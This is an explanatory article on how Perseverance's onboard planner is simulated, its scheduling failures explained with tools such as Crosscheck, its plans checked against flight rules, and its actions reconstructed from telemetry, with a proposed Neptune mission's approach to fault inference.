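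The team chose this approach even though a Monte Carlo method was available. Chi and colleagues had developed their simulations with Perseverance in mind, and JPL's page on the Neptune project describes Copilot as a way to assess how changes in activity durations could affect a plan. The team could still use such methods to choose settings or study a difficult case, even if it does not need them to approve every plan.

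The rover's actual day may often differ from the most likely day, which is the one the team simulates. If a plan contained ten optional activities, each with an independent 96% chance of running, all ten would run only about two times in three. The team can accept this because losing one optional activity rarely does much harm. Its approach works if the days it has not simulated are also acceptable.

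The rover's record suggests that they usually are. By December 2025, Chien reports, the onboard planner had operated for over 400 plans covering more than 700 sols, during which the rover drove more than 20 kilometres and collected more than ten rock cores. This is far more evidence than the Neptune studies provide, and it comes from real operations. It does not show how often SSim predicted the day correctly, or how many lost activities a wider set of simulations would have saved. The record is also too short to rule out rare but serious losses. Even if none of 400 plans had led to one, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75% per plan.

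### When one simulation would be unsafe

Simulating only the most likely day can miss a mistake that matters on unusual days. In the earlier example of a missing deadline, the pictures missed the relay pass only after a long drive. A simulation with a drive of normal length would not reveal the mistake, however accurate it was. If long drives happened on one day in 20, 100 random runs would almost certainly include at least one long drive.

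On Mars, the scientists might lose a day because of that mistake. The rover would still be there the next morning, and they could take new pictures or choose different targets. A rover or lander with a serious fault can usually stop and wait for help. A spacecraft flying past Triton cannot stop, its operators are too far away to react in time, and an observation it misses may be impossible to repeat.

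Relying on only the most likely simulation is also unsafe when a plan can lead to very different days. If a plume has a 30% chance of being active, the most likely simulation contains no active plume. The team would then approve the plan without seeing how the follow-up observations affect mapping, power or storage, even though it wrote the conditional goal for an active plume. The team should at least simulate the day with and without an active plume, and add a camera fault to each case if a fault could lead to the loss of something irreplaceable.

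Plans close to a limit need similar care. A small error in predicted battery charge makes little difference when the rover has plenty of charge to spare, but on a sol with little margin it could determine whether the rover makes an important observation. Fault protection would not help much, because dropping the observation may be the correct way to save energy and keep the spacecraft safe, even though the scientists would lose their data.

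The shortcut could become inadequate even for Perseverance. When the onboard planner first took over, the ground software added constraints to every plan that enforced the order of activities and limited how far they could move. Loosening these constraints lets the rover use its time better, but it also increases the number of ways a sol can go. As its power source gradually declines, the rover will also have less spare energy to absorb errors. The team could respond without returning to its original "multiverse" by adding a few deliberately difficult cases, such as a cold sol with a long drive and a low battery. These cases would show whether a plausible bad day threatens anything the team is unwilling to lose, though they would not give probabilities.

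## Explaining the schedule and approving the plan

A simulation can show that an observation is missing from the schedule without showing why. Before approving a plan, operators want to know why the software left out one activity, why it scheduled another for a particular time, and what change would make everything fit. They also want to know how small a problem on Mars could cause an activity to drop out of the schedule.

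If the software schedules an activity at a bad time, people can usually tell which constraint they forgot to enter. It is harder to tell why the software left an activity out, because any of the activity's constraints could have blocked it. JPL built a tool called Crosscheck mainly for that case.

### How Crosscheck finds the cause

When operators finish entering activities in COCPIT, they run Copilot, the scheduler on the ground. COCPIT marks any activity that Copilot could not place and links to Crosscheck, which displays the schedule as Copilot built it, one activity at a time. For each scheduled activity, users can see which start times its constraints allowed. That normally explains its timing, since Copilot usually picks the earliest one.

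When an activity fails to schedule, Crosscheck looks for the point in the queue where it stopped fitting (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020, *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover*). Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with the failed activity and only the first half of the activities ahead of it. If the failed activity now fits, the conflict involves something in the second half. Crosscheck keeps halving the range, so a queue of 60 activities takes about six runs. The last activity placed before the failure is the one in conflict, and changing anything lower in the queue would not help.

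A halving search finds the earliest conflict if each extra activity only makes the schedule tighter. But an activity can also help another by sharing a preheat with it, and the search might then find a later conflict instead.

Crosscheck next looks for the smallest set of constraints that clash. It first finds the start times each constraint allows on its own. If a constraint allows none, that constraint is the cause. Otherwise it compares constraints in pairs, then in threes, until it finds a combination with no start time in common. The number of possible combinations doubles with each extra constraint, but *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* reports that realistic plans never produced a clashing set larger than three.

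If these constraints do leave a possible start time, the cause is energy, peak power, heating or sleep, which the scheduler checks afterwards. Often no single activity causes an energy shortage, so Crosscheck ranks all the activities before a chosen time by the energy they used. In one sample plan, heating the drive motors had used about 232 watt-hours and heating the arm about 162, while the next item had used only 19. An operator trying to save energy would start with the first two.

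In the 2020 version, this list could mislead operators. If the battery was full at 10:00, nothing earlier could have caused a shortage at 14:00, but the list still included the earlier activities. An operator could have moved one of them without reducing the shortage. The developers planned to remove such entries.

### A missing panorama

Suppose a plan contains three activities, in this order of priority:

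| Activity | Constraints | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Close-up of a rock | 90 minutes; starts no earlier than 11:00; claims the mast | 11:00 to 12:30 |
| Panorama of a cliff | 40 minutes; between 11:30 and 13:00, before the cliff is in shadow; after the close-up; claims the mast | Missing |
| Film of dust devils | 20 minutes; optional; from 13:30 | 13:30 to 13:50 |

The panorama must start by 12:20 to finish by 13:00, but the close-up does not end until 12:30. Crosscheck would identify the close-up as the conflicting activity and report two pairs of conflicting constraints. The panorama's time window conflicts with its dependency on the close-up and with its need for the mast.

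An operator might still wonder why the plan has room for an optional film but not for the panorama. This is a contrastive question, because it compares what the software did with what the operator expected. Software can answer it by making the operator's alternative a requirement, building a new schedule and comparing that schedule with the original. Here, the panorama would still be left out if the film were removed, so the film did not displace it.

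The operator could then ask why the close-up does not start at 10:50. If it did, the panorama would run from 12:20 to 13:00, but the arm would need longer heating in the colder morning. Suppose this leaves too little energy for the film. The operator can then see that an earlier close-up means choosing between the panorama and the film.

If Copilot finds no schedule containing the alternative, a more thorough search might still find one. For Perseverance, Copilot's result is more useful than that of a more thorough search, because the rover's planner has the same limitation as Copilot.

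*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* cites two surveys of the questions people ask planning software, by Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) and by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020). Crosscheck focuses on explaining why the scheduler behaved as it did under the given constraints. Operators can compare alternatives by editing the plan and rerunning Copilot.

### Choosing which constraint to relax

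A repair has to resolve every clashing set. Here the time window is in both pairs, so widening it resolves them, while removing the dependency would leave the clash over the mast.

| Change | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let the panorama finish at 13:10 | Runs from 12:30 to 13:10 | The last frames may be in shadow |
| Shorten the panorama to 30 minutes | Runs from 12:30 to 13:00 | Fewer frames |
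| Start the close-up at 10:50 | Panorama runs from 12:20 to 13:00 | The film drops out |
| Remove the dependency | Panorama still missing | No benefit |

Software can find changes that work, but it cannot account for whether scientists would rather lose a few frames or the film unless someone has entered that preference. Some changes are also unrealistic. In an example from Yelamanchili and colleagues, an activity clashes with a relay pass. Science planners cannot move the pass or change which activities may run during it, so they would change the activity's time window.

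In 2020, Crosscheck identified which constraints to reconsider, and people worked out the new values themselves. Its developers planned to have it suggest new values too. This would save time, but always suggesting the smallest change could encourage people to accept a schedule that only just works.

### Plans that break after a small delay

All three successful repairs leave the panorama with no time to spare. If it has to finish by 13:10, it must start at exactly 12:30, and it will drop out of the schedule if the close-up runs one minute late. Perseverance's engineers call such an activity brittle. Crosscheck would report no problem, because the panorama is in the schedule.

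Operators can estimate how brittle an activity is by subtracting its planned start from its latest permitted start. If the scientists could accept more shadow, letting the panorama finish at 13:25 would give it 15 minutes of flexibility. That figure does not measure how likely a 15-minute delay is. Yelamanchili and colleagues mention another tool that counts how often each activity fails across many simulated runs of the ground scheduler.

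Slow heating can cause such a delay. Perseverance's ground software adds helper activities that protect against it, and Hazelrig and colleagues compare these activities to a "shock absorber".

Suppose the panorama's camera normally needs 30 minutes of heating, so the heaters come on at 12:00 for a 12:30 start. On a cold sol, heating takes 42 minutes and the camera is not ready until 12:42. If a helper activity starts the heating at 11:40, the camera is ready at 12:22 on a cold sol, but on a normal sol the rover uses extra energy to keep it warm until 12:30.

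If the close-up ran late, the helper activity would make no difference, and the team would need to widen the panorama's window or give the close-up a cutoff. Extra heating does not suit every instrument either. Waldram notes that SHERLOC, the spectrometer on the arm, has only a narrow margin between its minimum and maximum temperatures and does not tolerate flexible heating well.

A team can also write the plan so that losing one activity doesn't cause later ones to be dropped. Parjan and Gaines tested a chain of four activities, A to D, in which B ran so long that C no longer fitted. D was dropped too when it required C to have finished, but it ran when the plan also allowed it to run if C had not been scheduled. Allowing this would be wrong if D needed C, for example to photograph something that C was meant to uncover.

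### When the explanation does not match the rover

Crosscheck explains one schedule that Copilot built from forecasts, while the rover keeps building new schedules from its own measurements. An explanation can therefore be correct for Copilot's schedule but wrong for the one the rover follows.

To test an explanation of why an activity is blocked, operators can vary the uncertain inputs by about as much as recent forecasts have been wrong. If the same constraint still blocks the activity, the explanation will probably also be correct on Mars.

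| Explanation on the ground | What differs on the rover | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The film lacks energy | The battery is fuller than predicted | Perhaps not; the film may run |
| The panorama's window closes too soon after the close-up | The battery is fuller than predicted | Yes |
| The panorama's window closes too soon after the close-up | The close-up ends 15 minutes early | No; the panorama may run, if it is in the plan file and its camera is warm |

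Explanations based on energy or heating need the most caution, because the models behind them are the least reliable. But simpler rules in the ground software can also be wrong. One cause of anomalies that Waldram lists is incorrect rules about which activities may run in parallel. Crosscheck's explanation could then be based on a conflict that does not exist on the rover.

An error shared by Copilot and the rover is harder to detect. Waldram traces about half of the six anomaly reports involving failed activities to flaws in the heating data that engineers prepare for the planner. If Copilot and the rover both used a faulty heating table, Crosscheck's explanation would match the rover's decision but still be wrong about how long the motors took to warm up.

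Operators can also make the change an explanation suggests and run the new plan in SSim. If the activity then runs, that is some confirmation that they found a real cause, although SSim cannot reveal errors in the forecasts it uses. After the sol, engineers can make a better check with Reich and Chien's diagnostic tool, which reruns the scheduling code from the conditions the rover recorded.

### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

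Crosscheck's developers held weekly sessions in which science planners created plans, ran Copilot and diagnosed the failures. They report that in most cases users could clearly tell what to change from just the short notes attached to a failed activity. This is more useful than a survey of whether people liked the tool, because the users had to solve a problem with it. Some found terms such as "valid intervals" unfamiliar, and they could not understand everything on the screen without knowing that Copilot works in priority order.

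The feedback was informal, though, and the developers give no success rate or comparison with people working without Crosscheck. They also wanted the tool to build confidence in the scheduler, but the sessions did not distinguish greater confidence from better judgment. If an explanation makes people equally confident in good and bad schedules, it could make approval less safe.

A fairer test would give operators plans with known mistakes, some with explanations and some without. Some of the explanations should be right about Copilot but wrong about the rover. The researchers could record whether operators corrected the plan, how long they took and how sure they were. Explanations would have improved judgment if operators found more mistakes with them, but would have done harm if operators only became surer, including when they were wrong.

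Waldram gives more weight to experience in explaining how Perseverance's operators came to trust the system, citing their growing familiarity with constraints, the developers' checks of the ground model, and the time and energy the planner saved. Crosscheck may have contributed by helping people learn how the scheduler behaves, but this record is not enough to isolate its effect.

### Checking the flight rules

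A schedule can satisfy every constraint in the plan and still break a flight rule. Some flight rules guard against faults that engineers found in testing and never fully fixed, and others prevent awkward or inefficient operations. When Perseverance landed, software did not yet cover about 740 of its flight rules, and each team largely checked its own share. Checking all 740 would take one person about two hours at ten seconds per rule.

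JPL's *FRESH* program can reduce this work by automatically checking command sequences against flight rules, although its support for Perseverance is only a prototype. Many rules forbid a command under a certain condition. If the command is not in the day's sequences, the program can clear the rule without anyone checking the condition. JPL estimates that this often leaves 20 to 50 rules for people to check. They may be able to settle many of these quickly because they already know, for example, whether the spacecraft is in safe mode.

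Timing rules are harder to check with an onboard planner. Suppose a rule forbids one command within 60 seconds of another. Software can compare the times if both commands are in one sequence with fixed times. But if they are in separate activities that the planner can move, the interval between them is not fixed until the rover runs them. FRESH reads sequences one at a time and does not simulate them, so it could not check this rule reliably. A simulation would check only one possible interval, so the team would need to enter a constraint that always keeps the activities far enough apart.

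Parjan and Gaines report that engineers resolved 57 anomalies while testing the planner's first release, some with software fixes and others with workarounds such as new flight rules. A new rule avoids the risk of changing the software, but it adds to what reviewers must check in later plans.

A team that has a good reason to go ahead despite a rule can request a waiver. Hazelrig and colleagues list procedures for requesting and submitting waivers and for reporting how teams dealt with each rule, but they do not specify who grants a waiver. *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020 Robotic Operations* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) describes five operations teams that report to the mission managers: science, instruments, engineering, robotics and ground data systems. Disputes that the teams could not settle would presumably go to those managers.

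### The final review

Because the teams build the plan together in COCPIT, most objections should come up well before the end of the shift. Engineers also review the SSim results for problems they would not see in the schedule alone. For about the first six months, a specialist called the OBP Chair (after the onboard planner) helped build and validate the new files, then handed those duties to other engineers.

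The last planning meeting is called reconciliation. Lydia Kivrak, a student collaborator at the University of Florida, explains that the team goes over the plan once more and locks it, about six hours after planning began. Other staff then finish preparing the uplink. Resolving a serious objection at this meeting may mean scheduling, simulating and rule-checking the plan again, so it helps to find brittle activities and awkward rules earlier.

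The team also decided in advance what to do if it could not rely on the review. It listed simulator problems that left a gap in command validation as one reason to return to a master sequence. As of March 2025, it had never had to do so for normal planning.

Waldram counts 25 anomaly reports related to Simple Planner between October 2023 and March 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. Far more of the reports concerned problems that people caught on the ground, some during simulation, than problems on the rover. This is good evidence that the checks are worth doing, but it does not show how many mistakes got through without causing a visible problem.

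### Protection after approval

If reviewers approve a bad plan, the rover still has the protections that guard against mistakes in ordinary commands. The protections Gaines lists are checks for conflicting activities and monitors for power draw, battery charge and temperature. Engineers added more monitors for battery charge and for errors in the plan. The planner's sleep requests go through the same check as commands from Earth, so that the rover does not sleep through a communication window.

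In 2022, before the onboard planner took over, these protections corrected a human judgment during a drive. The team planned to drive about 200 metres across ground that included a sandy ripple the rover had crossed four months earlier. Operators had set a limit of 60% wheel slip, and the rover stopped after 20 metres when it measured 65.5%.

For the next attempt, the operators raised that limit to 90%, but the rover stopped again because its average slip was too high. They changed the limits once more, and the rover got across on the third attempt. According to Verma and colleagues, the team drew on experience from earlier rovers to do this safely. But people can relax a protection as well as set it, so a change to a fault limit needs at least as much review as the drive itself.

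The protections also keep the rover safe more reliably than they preserve its work. Gaines reports two planner anomalies in the first year that made the team lose activities, including one in which the rover rejected a plan file. If the team let the panorama finish too late, the rover could take useless pictures of a cliff in deep shadow, and no fault monitor would trigger because the rover would be safe.

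## Reconstructing what the spacecraft did

Perseverance's operators used to treat the plan they had sent as a good enough record of what the rover did and when. Connell and colleagues explain that this no longer works, because the schedule on board can differ greatly from the one on the ground. After each downlink, the team has to work out what the rover did before anyone can judge whether the day went well.

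The rover also does much more than people request. Gaines reports that the planner's first year included more than 22,000 activities, of which people had requested about 7,000. The rest were presumably the wake-ups, shutdowns and heating that the planner adds itself.

### From telemetry back to the request

To "close the U", engineers have to tie each reading or event record to the command that caused it. Castano and colleagues report that uplink and downlink teams historically built their own tools without close coordination. The Perseverance and Europa Clipper missions have tried to change this. Clipper's tools store predicted and actual values in the same format, so an engineer can easily compare the battery charge forecast for noon with the charge the spacecraft measured.

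Under a timed sequence, an engineer who sees that the mast moved at 11:54:30 can look up which command was due then. With an onboard planner, the time alone doesn't identify the activity, but the plan file gives every activity an identifier and names the command sequence it runs. Reviewers can use these to trace an event record to the activity that caused it, and then to the scientists' reasons for requesting that activity.

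The whole review has five steps:

1. Establish which activities ran, when they started, and whether they finished, failed or reached their cutoff.
2. Match them to what people requested. Activities that never started need particular attention, because they leave no start record for anyone to notice.
3. Find out why the planner chose those times and why it left anything out.
4. Judge whether the result was acceptable to the people who asked for it.
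5. Give the next planning team the spacecraft's true state, including its battery charge, temperatures and position, and a list of the work that remains.

Rossi and colleagues found that once someone has reconstructed what ran, onboard autonomy has no direct effect on much of the remaining analysis, such as checking subsystems or studying the science data. Other people's work therefore depends on the first two steps, while the third can often wait if nothing looks odd.

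They also found that "why" means different things to people in different roles. Suppose the planner dropped an observation on a cold sol. A power engineer may want to know what used the energy (the heaters), while the scientist who lost the observation may want to know why the planner dropped that one and not another (its place in the queue).

The fourth step requires more than a record that an activity succeeded. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft: Downlink Analysis of Onboard Decisions and Execution Anomalies* (Bhamidipati, Rossi and Castano, 2024) describes a spacecraft that vibrates while taking three pictures. The software finishes without an error and logs a success, but the pictures are blurry. The paper's reconstruction therefore records separately whether a task was completed and whether it achieved its scientific goal. Software can determine the first from event records, but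 someone may have to look at the pictures to judge the second.

### Perseverance's review tools

The review starts with PlanSummary, a data product that Reich and Chien describe as a snapshot of the entire schedule, with the status of each activity and the conditions at the start and end. Ground software reads the planner's telemetry, rebuilds the schedules and matches them to the files that the team sent to the spacecraft. Another program, Rounds, checks telemetry against rules that engineers write, such as a limit on a reading, so people don't have to inspect every value.

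Engineers then open the Simple Planner dashboard, which shows how the schedule changed through the day. They can see an activity move to a different time, or drop out and return, and compare this with the limits operators set for it. This comparison is often enough to explain what the planner did. For example, if an observation started at 13:30 and its window opened at 13:30, the planner started it as early as it could.

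Next, a program called AutoRML creates an as-run plan by copying the tactical plan and changing the times to match the latest data. People can open the as-run plan in COCPIT. At first, the temporary planner specialist was responsible for producing it. Engineers use it to estimate the rover's power loads and to start the next SSim simulation from the last known schedule, so a mistake in it can affect the next plan.

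An as-run plan can include activities the rover hasn't carried out yet, because the data from an afternoon relay pass contain both what has already happened and the planner's forecast for the rest of the schedule. The next team should therefore treat the time listed for an evening observation as a prediction.

If the timing still doesn't make sense, engineers can use a diagnostic tool called test_gen. It reruns the flight scheduling code from the rover's initial conditions and produces a full trace of the scheduling steps, which shows how the planner arrived at the schedule in PlanSummary. It also rebuilds the planner's projections of energy, peak power and shared equipment.

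The team practised the whole cycle before the planner went into use. In August 2023, Waldram and his colleagues ran a sol on a realistic testbed on Earth, then used the data to plan the next sol.

### Tracing a late drive

Suppose the downlink team opens the as-run plan for a driving sol and finds these times:

| Activity | Predicted | As run |
|---|---|---|
| Remote science | 11:30 to 12:30 | 11:30 to 12:30 |
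| Drive | 12:30 to 13:50 | 13:01 to 14:21 |
| Post-drive imaging | 13:50 to 14:25 | 14:21 to 14:56 |
| Film of dust devils (optional) | 14:25 to 14:45 | 12:41 to 13:01 |

The drive started 31 minutes late, after the film had run. At first sight, the planner seems to have delayed the mandatory drive to make room for the optional film.

The team looks at the dashboard and the event records. At 12:30 the motors were still too cold, so the plan controller pushed the drive back. At 12:40 it vetoed the drive because the delay had grown too long, and the planner built a new schedule with the film at 12:41 and the drive at 13:11.

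To find out whether the film had displaced the drive, engineers rerun the scheduler from the conditions at 12:40. The trace shows that the planner placed the drive first. The commit window lasted until 12:41 and the heating table allowed 30 minutes to warm the motors, so the earliest valid start was 13:11. The planner then placed the film in the gap before the drive.

The rerun does not explain why the drive began at 13:01, because the plan controller made that change after the planner had finished. To explain it, the engineers need the event records and the motor temperatures. The motors were ready at 12:55, but the film was still running. When it ended at 13:01, the controller pulled the drive forward. Slow heating caused 25 minutes of the delay and the film caused the other six.

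The heaters had come on at 12:00, as planned, but warming the motors took 55 minutes instead of 30. The rerun cannot reveal that the 30-minute estimate was wrong because it uses the same heating table as the rover. The engineers therefore check the temperature data from recent sols and find that the motors usually need about 55 minutes at that time of day. Earlier tables had allowed for this, but someone had prepared the latest one from an outdated forecast.

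The result was still acceptable. The rover finished its pictures about an hour before the 16:00 relay pass, so they reached the scientists in time, and the scientists also got their film. But the next planning team needs a corrected heating table. It also needs the measured battery charge, because the heaters ran longer than forecast.

### How much planner data to send to Earth

The engineers in this example could find the cause because they had the conditions from 12:40. A real sol averages about 16 such scheduling cycles, and a busy one can have 55. The planner goes through many versions of the schedule in each cycle.

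A full record of all this would help engineers diagnose problems, but it would take up space in the downlink. With the rerun tool, the rover can send the starting conditions instead, and engineers can recompute the steps on Earth, provided the same code makes the same choices from the same conditions. They only need to do this for the few decisions that puzzle them.

For this to work, the record must include everything that affected the planner's choice. Engineers also need the exact versions of the flight code and tables the rover was using. If they rerun the 12:40 schedule with the corrected heating table, for example, they will get a different schedule and could wrongly conclude that the planner malfunctioned.

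If the planner's data arrive late, the team can still do much of the review. Ordinary event records would show that the film started at 12:41 and the drive at 13:01, and temperature readings would show when the motors were ready. But without the 12:40 schedule, someone might blame the film for the whole delay and remove it from the next plan. Removing it would save at most a few minutes and leave the faulty heating table in use.

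Even complete data are less useful if they arrive after the next planning shift has started. The team may already have planned from a predicted battery charge and left extra margin in case the prediction was wrong. If the planner's data never arrive, engineers may still be able to tell what ran, but they will have to infer why it ran from the plan file and the rest of the telemetry.

These problems would be worse at Neptune. In Castano and colleagues' design study, engineering data and science data must share a limited downlink. The spacecraft may be unable to send its full state every time the planner runs, or all the images that its software searched for plumes. The designers propose sending compact snapshots of the planner's state and using models on the ground to estimate some of the missing information.

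Rossi and colleagues' reconstruction tool uses event records that the MEXEC planner already produces for the start, end and status of each task, so it requires no change to the flight software. But existing records may not contain what reviewers need to explain a decision, so they also want flight and ground software developers to work closely together on new telemetry. A missing field is much easier to fix during development than after a flyby, when the data has already gone unrecorded.

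The team also has to decide how much uncertainty it can accept in exchange for a smaller downlink. In 2022, Verma and colleagues listed a study of that trade-off as future work. Such a study could help a mission choose between, for example, sending a battery reading every minute and sending one every ten minutes and using the space saved to send more data about the planner.

### Matching a flyby to its simulations

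In the Neptune design, engineers can compare the telemetry after downlink with simulations that the team ran before the flyby, but they have to choose which simulations to use. An average of the runs would be a poor choice because it may not match any of them. If the spacecraft photographs a plume for 15 minutes in half the runs and not at all in the others, the average is seven and a half minutes.

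Engineers instead narrow the simulations to the cluster closest to what the spacecraft did. If the spacecraft photographed a plume and the northern site but missed the southern one, they would look at runs with the same result. The tool then overlays the tasks and spacecraft states from those runs on the actual data. A battery charge that looks normal among all the simulations might be clearly too low for a flyby with those observations.

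Engineers can similarly filter the event records, hiding those that match the chosen cluster. The tool then shows only the records that the simulations did not predict and the predicted records that never appeared in the telemetry. The missing records may be more useful than the unexpected ones, because a person reading a long list can easily overlook something that isn't there.

But the filter could hide a fault. If the closest cluster consists of runs in which the camera resets, the tool would treat the records of a real reset as expected and remove them from the list. A mission could avoid this by always displaying fault records, even when they match a simulation.

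The design has two more detailed tools for decisions that still look strange. Plan Reconstruction replays the planner's successive plans and compares them with what the spacecraft actually did. Downlink Inspector lists a task's priority, the order in which the planner scheduled the tasks, and the times that each kind of constraint left available. It gives much the same information as Crosscheck, but for the schedule the planner built in flight.

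In the first Neptune user study, a spacecraft engineer suggested that if the planner's own data had not arrived, looking through the clusters "could give us a sense of what the onboard planner chose". This would be a useful stopgap, but engineers would need more telemetry to tell apart runs that end with the same observations for different reasons, such as a camera reset or an observation that ran long.

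### Scoring the match

When there are thousands of simulations, people need software to find the closest ones. Bhamidipati and colleagues use dynamic time warping, a method from speech recognition that can match words spoken at different speeds. It stretches or compresses parts of two records to line them up, then measures how much they still differ. One score compares the tasks, and another compares spacecraft states such as power or storage.

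The task score depends on how well the actual and simulated times overlap. If a task ran from 12:00 to 12:20 and a simulation had it from 12:05 to 12:25, the two times share 15 of the 25 minutes they cover, for an overlap of 0.6. If the times don't overlap, the score is negative, and its size is the gap between them divided by the whole period from the start of the earlier one to the end of the later one. Overlap alone would give zero however far apart they were. If both last 20 minutes, a 10-minute gap gives −10/50, or −0.2, while a 100-minute gap gives −100/140, or about −0.7.

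For spacecraft states, the method compares values as fractions of their permitted range. It then selects the runs with the highest task scores and the runs with the highest state scores, and keeps those that appear in both groups. The closest match is the run with the highest value of:

(task score + state score) / 2

Both scores range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match.

Bhamidipati and colleagues tested the method on a simulated hour with ten tasks and five spacecraft states. They created 150 predictions by adding biases and noise to a single run, then compared them with two other simulated runs that stood in for the real flight. The run meant to resemble the predictions averaged scores of 0.78 for tasks and 0.85 for states. The run meant to differ scored about 0.001 and 0.13.

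The method separated the two runs clearly, but this was an easy test. All 150 predictions were variations on one outcome, so the software did not have to choose between several clusters. The unusual run was also so different that a person could see the difference on a graph. A harder test would include runs with the same observations but different causes, or a small power problem in an otherwise normal flyby.

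The score also does not measure whether a task achieved its goal, so a run with blurry pictures could score high. It isn't meant to be sensitive to small differences in start times either. This makes sense when the planner is free to move activities, but a delay of a few minutes can matter if it makes the pictures miss a relay pass. Reviewers would have to check image quality and deadlines separately.

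Even a high score is weaker evidence for the team's model than a single correct prediction made in advance, because the software picks the matching simulation after seeing the result. With 10,000 simulations to choose from, it may find a close match even if the model is poor. Engineers should therefore also check how many of the simulations resemble the flyby. If only three do, the spacecraft may have met unusual conditions, or the team may have badly underestimated how likely that outcome was. The team should try to find out which before using the same model to approve the next flyby.

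## Telling a fault from a planner's choice

Castano and colleagues warn that onboard autonomy can hide an underperforming subsystem by planning around it. If the battery holds less charge than it used to, the planner can schedule more sleep or leave out optional work, and every mandatory activity still runs. Under a timed sequence, operators would probably notice the weak battery sooner, because the spacecraft would attempt the same work as before and its charge would fall below the prediction.

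Operators can also mistake a sound decision for a fault. In an example from Verma and colleagues, a spacecraft at Neptune reaches its storage limit for images, so it skips further plume observations and takes extra readings of the magnetic field. Someone on Earth who sees the missing observations might suspect a camera fault.

### How replanning hides a decline

In an invented example, a rover's battery is losing capacity. Each sol, its operators request five mandatory activities and four optional ones. One mandatory activity is a standard drive that draws 120 watt-hours from the battery. The planner must keep the charge at or above 40%.

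| | Sol 100 | Sol 300 | Sol 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory activities completed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Optional activities completed | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Lowest charge | 46% | 42% | 40% |
| Charge used by the drive | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| Battery capacity this implies | 1,200 watt-hours | 1,090 watt-hours | 1,000 watt-hours |

The drive shows that the battery has lost a sixth of its capacity, although the top three rows give little cause for concern. Even the lowest charge will stop falling at 40%, because the planner will then stay within the limit by doing less work. Castano and colleagues point out that a spacecraft's state is easier to estimate when autonomy keeps it within limits. For the same reason, a state within its limits is weaker evidence that the hardware is healthy.

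Castano and colleagues wrote scenarios for the Neptune study to show what autonomy could do, but some of them would hide faults in the same way. In one, the software takes longer exposures, or combines more of them, when its pictures are noisy. If the camera's sensor were wearing out, the pictures would still look good but would take longer to make. In another, the spacecraft draws too much power during an engine burn, so fault protection interrupts a camera observation and the planner reschedules it. All the pictures reach Earth, so a scientist who looked only at them would have no reason to ask what had drawn the extra power.

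When the Neptune spacecraft looks for magnetic reconnection, in which field lines break and rejoin, it discards the detailed data if its software finds no event. If the software has failed and no longer finds events, the spacecraft discards the data engineers would need to discover the failure.

### Inferring what the telemetry leaves out

The Neptune mission's team would have only sparse data for finding such faults. Castano and colleagues propose software that combines the available telemetry with models of the spacecraft, its surroundings and the planner to find the explanations that fit best. It needs a model of the planner because many readings could result from either a fault or the planner's choice. For example, if the magnetometer, which measures the magnetic field, starts sending less data, the instrument may be failing or the planner may have lowered its sampling rate on purpose.

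Engineers start with two kinds of diagram. One, the state effect diagram, shows which states affect which others. In JPL's example, a magnetometer reading depends on the field around Neptune and Triton, the spacecraft's position, orientation and electromagnetic interference, and the instrument's temperature, health and settings. The diagram lets engineers model a few connected states at a time instead of the whole spacecraft, though it contains no equations.

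A goal elaboration diagram shows how the onboard software turns goals into actions. For the magnetometer, it would show that the software changes the sampling rate when the readings meet certain conditions, such as becoming more variable. Engineers can then check whether a change in the rate follows from the goal and the readings, without reading the planner's code.

The software combines these models in a factor graph, a network that links unknown states to "factors". Each factor is a function that scores how well a few values fit together. One factor might link the field strength at 10:00 to the strength at 10:01, because the field rarely jumps, and another might link the strength at 10:00 to the reading taken then. The probability of a complete set of states *x* is proportional to the product of all the factors:

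p(*x*) ∝ f₁(*x*₁) × f₂(*x*₁, *x*₂) × f₃(*x*₂) × …

The software searches for the states that make this product largest. If the errors follow a bell curve, this is the same as minimizing the total squared error, with more weight on precise measurements. Most measurements involve only a few states, so the software can solve large graphs efficiently.

To consider possible faults, JPL used MH-iSAM2, a software library that can compare several hypotheses. Suppose the magnetometer reads 100, 101, 140 and 102 nanoteslas in successive minutes. The software solves the graph with the third reading attached and again with it detached. The second version fits much better, so the reading was probably faulty. But detaching a reading never makes the remaining ones fit worse, so the model must also include a penalty for assuming a fault. Otherwise the software would detach every reading that fit poorly.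 The number of combinations doubles with each reading that might be faulty, so twenty such readings give more than a million, and the software has to drop the unlikely ones along the way.

### Ten passes without a plume

Castano and colleagues ask how an operator should interpret a report that the spacecraft found no plume on Triton. There may be no plume, the detector's threshold may be too high, or the camera's gain (its sensitivity setting) may be wrong. Since the spacecraft cannot send every image to Earth, the operator has to compare these explanations over many passes.

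The numbers in this example calculation are invented. A plume is visible on 30% of passes. A working detector catches 90% of visible plumes and gives a false alarm on 2% of passes with no visible plume. Before the first pass, engineers think there is a 1% chance that the detector is stuck and will always report "no plume". The spacecraft then reports no plume on ten passes in a row.

A working detector would report a plume on 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.284 of passes, and no plume on the other 0.716. The chance of ten negatives in a row is 0.716¹⁰, or about 0.035. With a stuck detector, ten negatives are certain. Bayes' rule says to multiply each hypothesis's prior probability by the chance of the evidence under that hypothesis, then divide by the total:

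0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.035) ≈ 0.22

The chance of a stuck detector has risen from 1% to 22%, which would justify some investigation. But the engineers have assumed that there are plumes to find. Suppose they add the hypothesis that this part of Triton has none, and give it a prior of 20%. A working detector would then report no plume on 98% of passes, and the chance of ten negatives would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. The new calculation is:

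0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.82 + 0.79 × 0.035) ≈ 0.05

| Hypothesis | Chance of ten negatives | Two hypotheses: before → after | Three hypotheses: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector works, plumes visible on 30% of passes | 0.035 | 99% → 78% | 79% → 14% |
| Detector is stuck | 1 | 1% → 22% | 1% → 5% |
| Detector works, no plumes here | 0.82 | Not listed | 20% → 81% |

Both calculations use the same telemetry and the same prior for a stuck detector. The resulting probability fell from 22% to 5% because the engineers listed another explanation.

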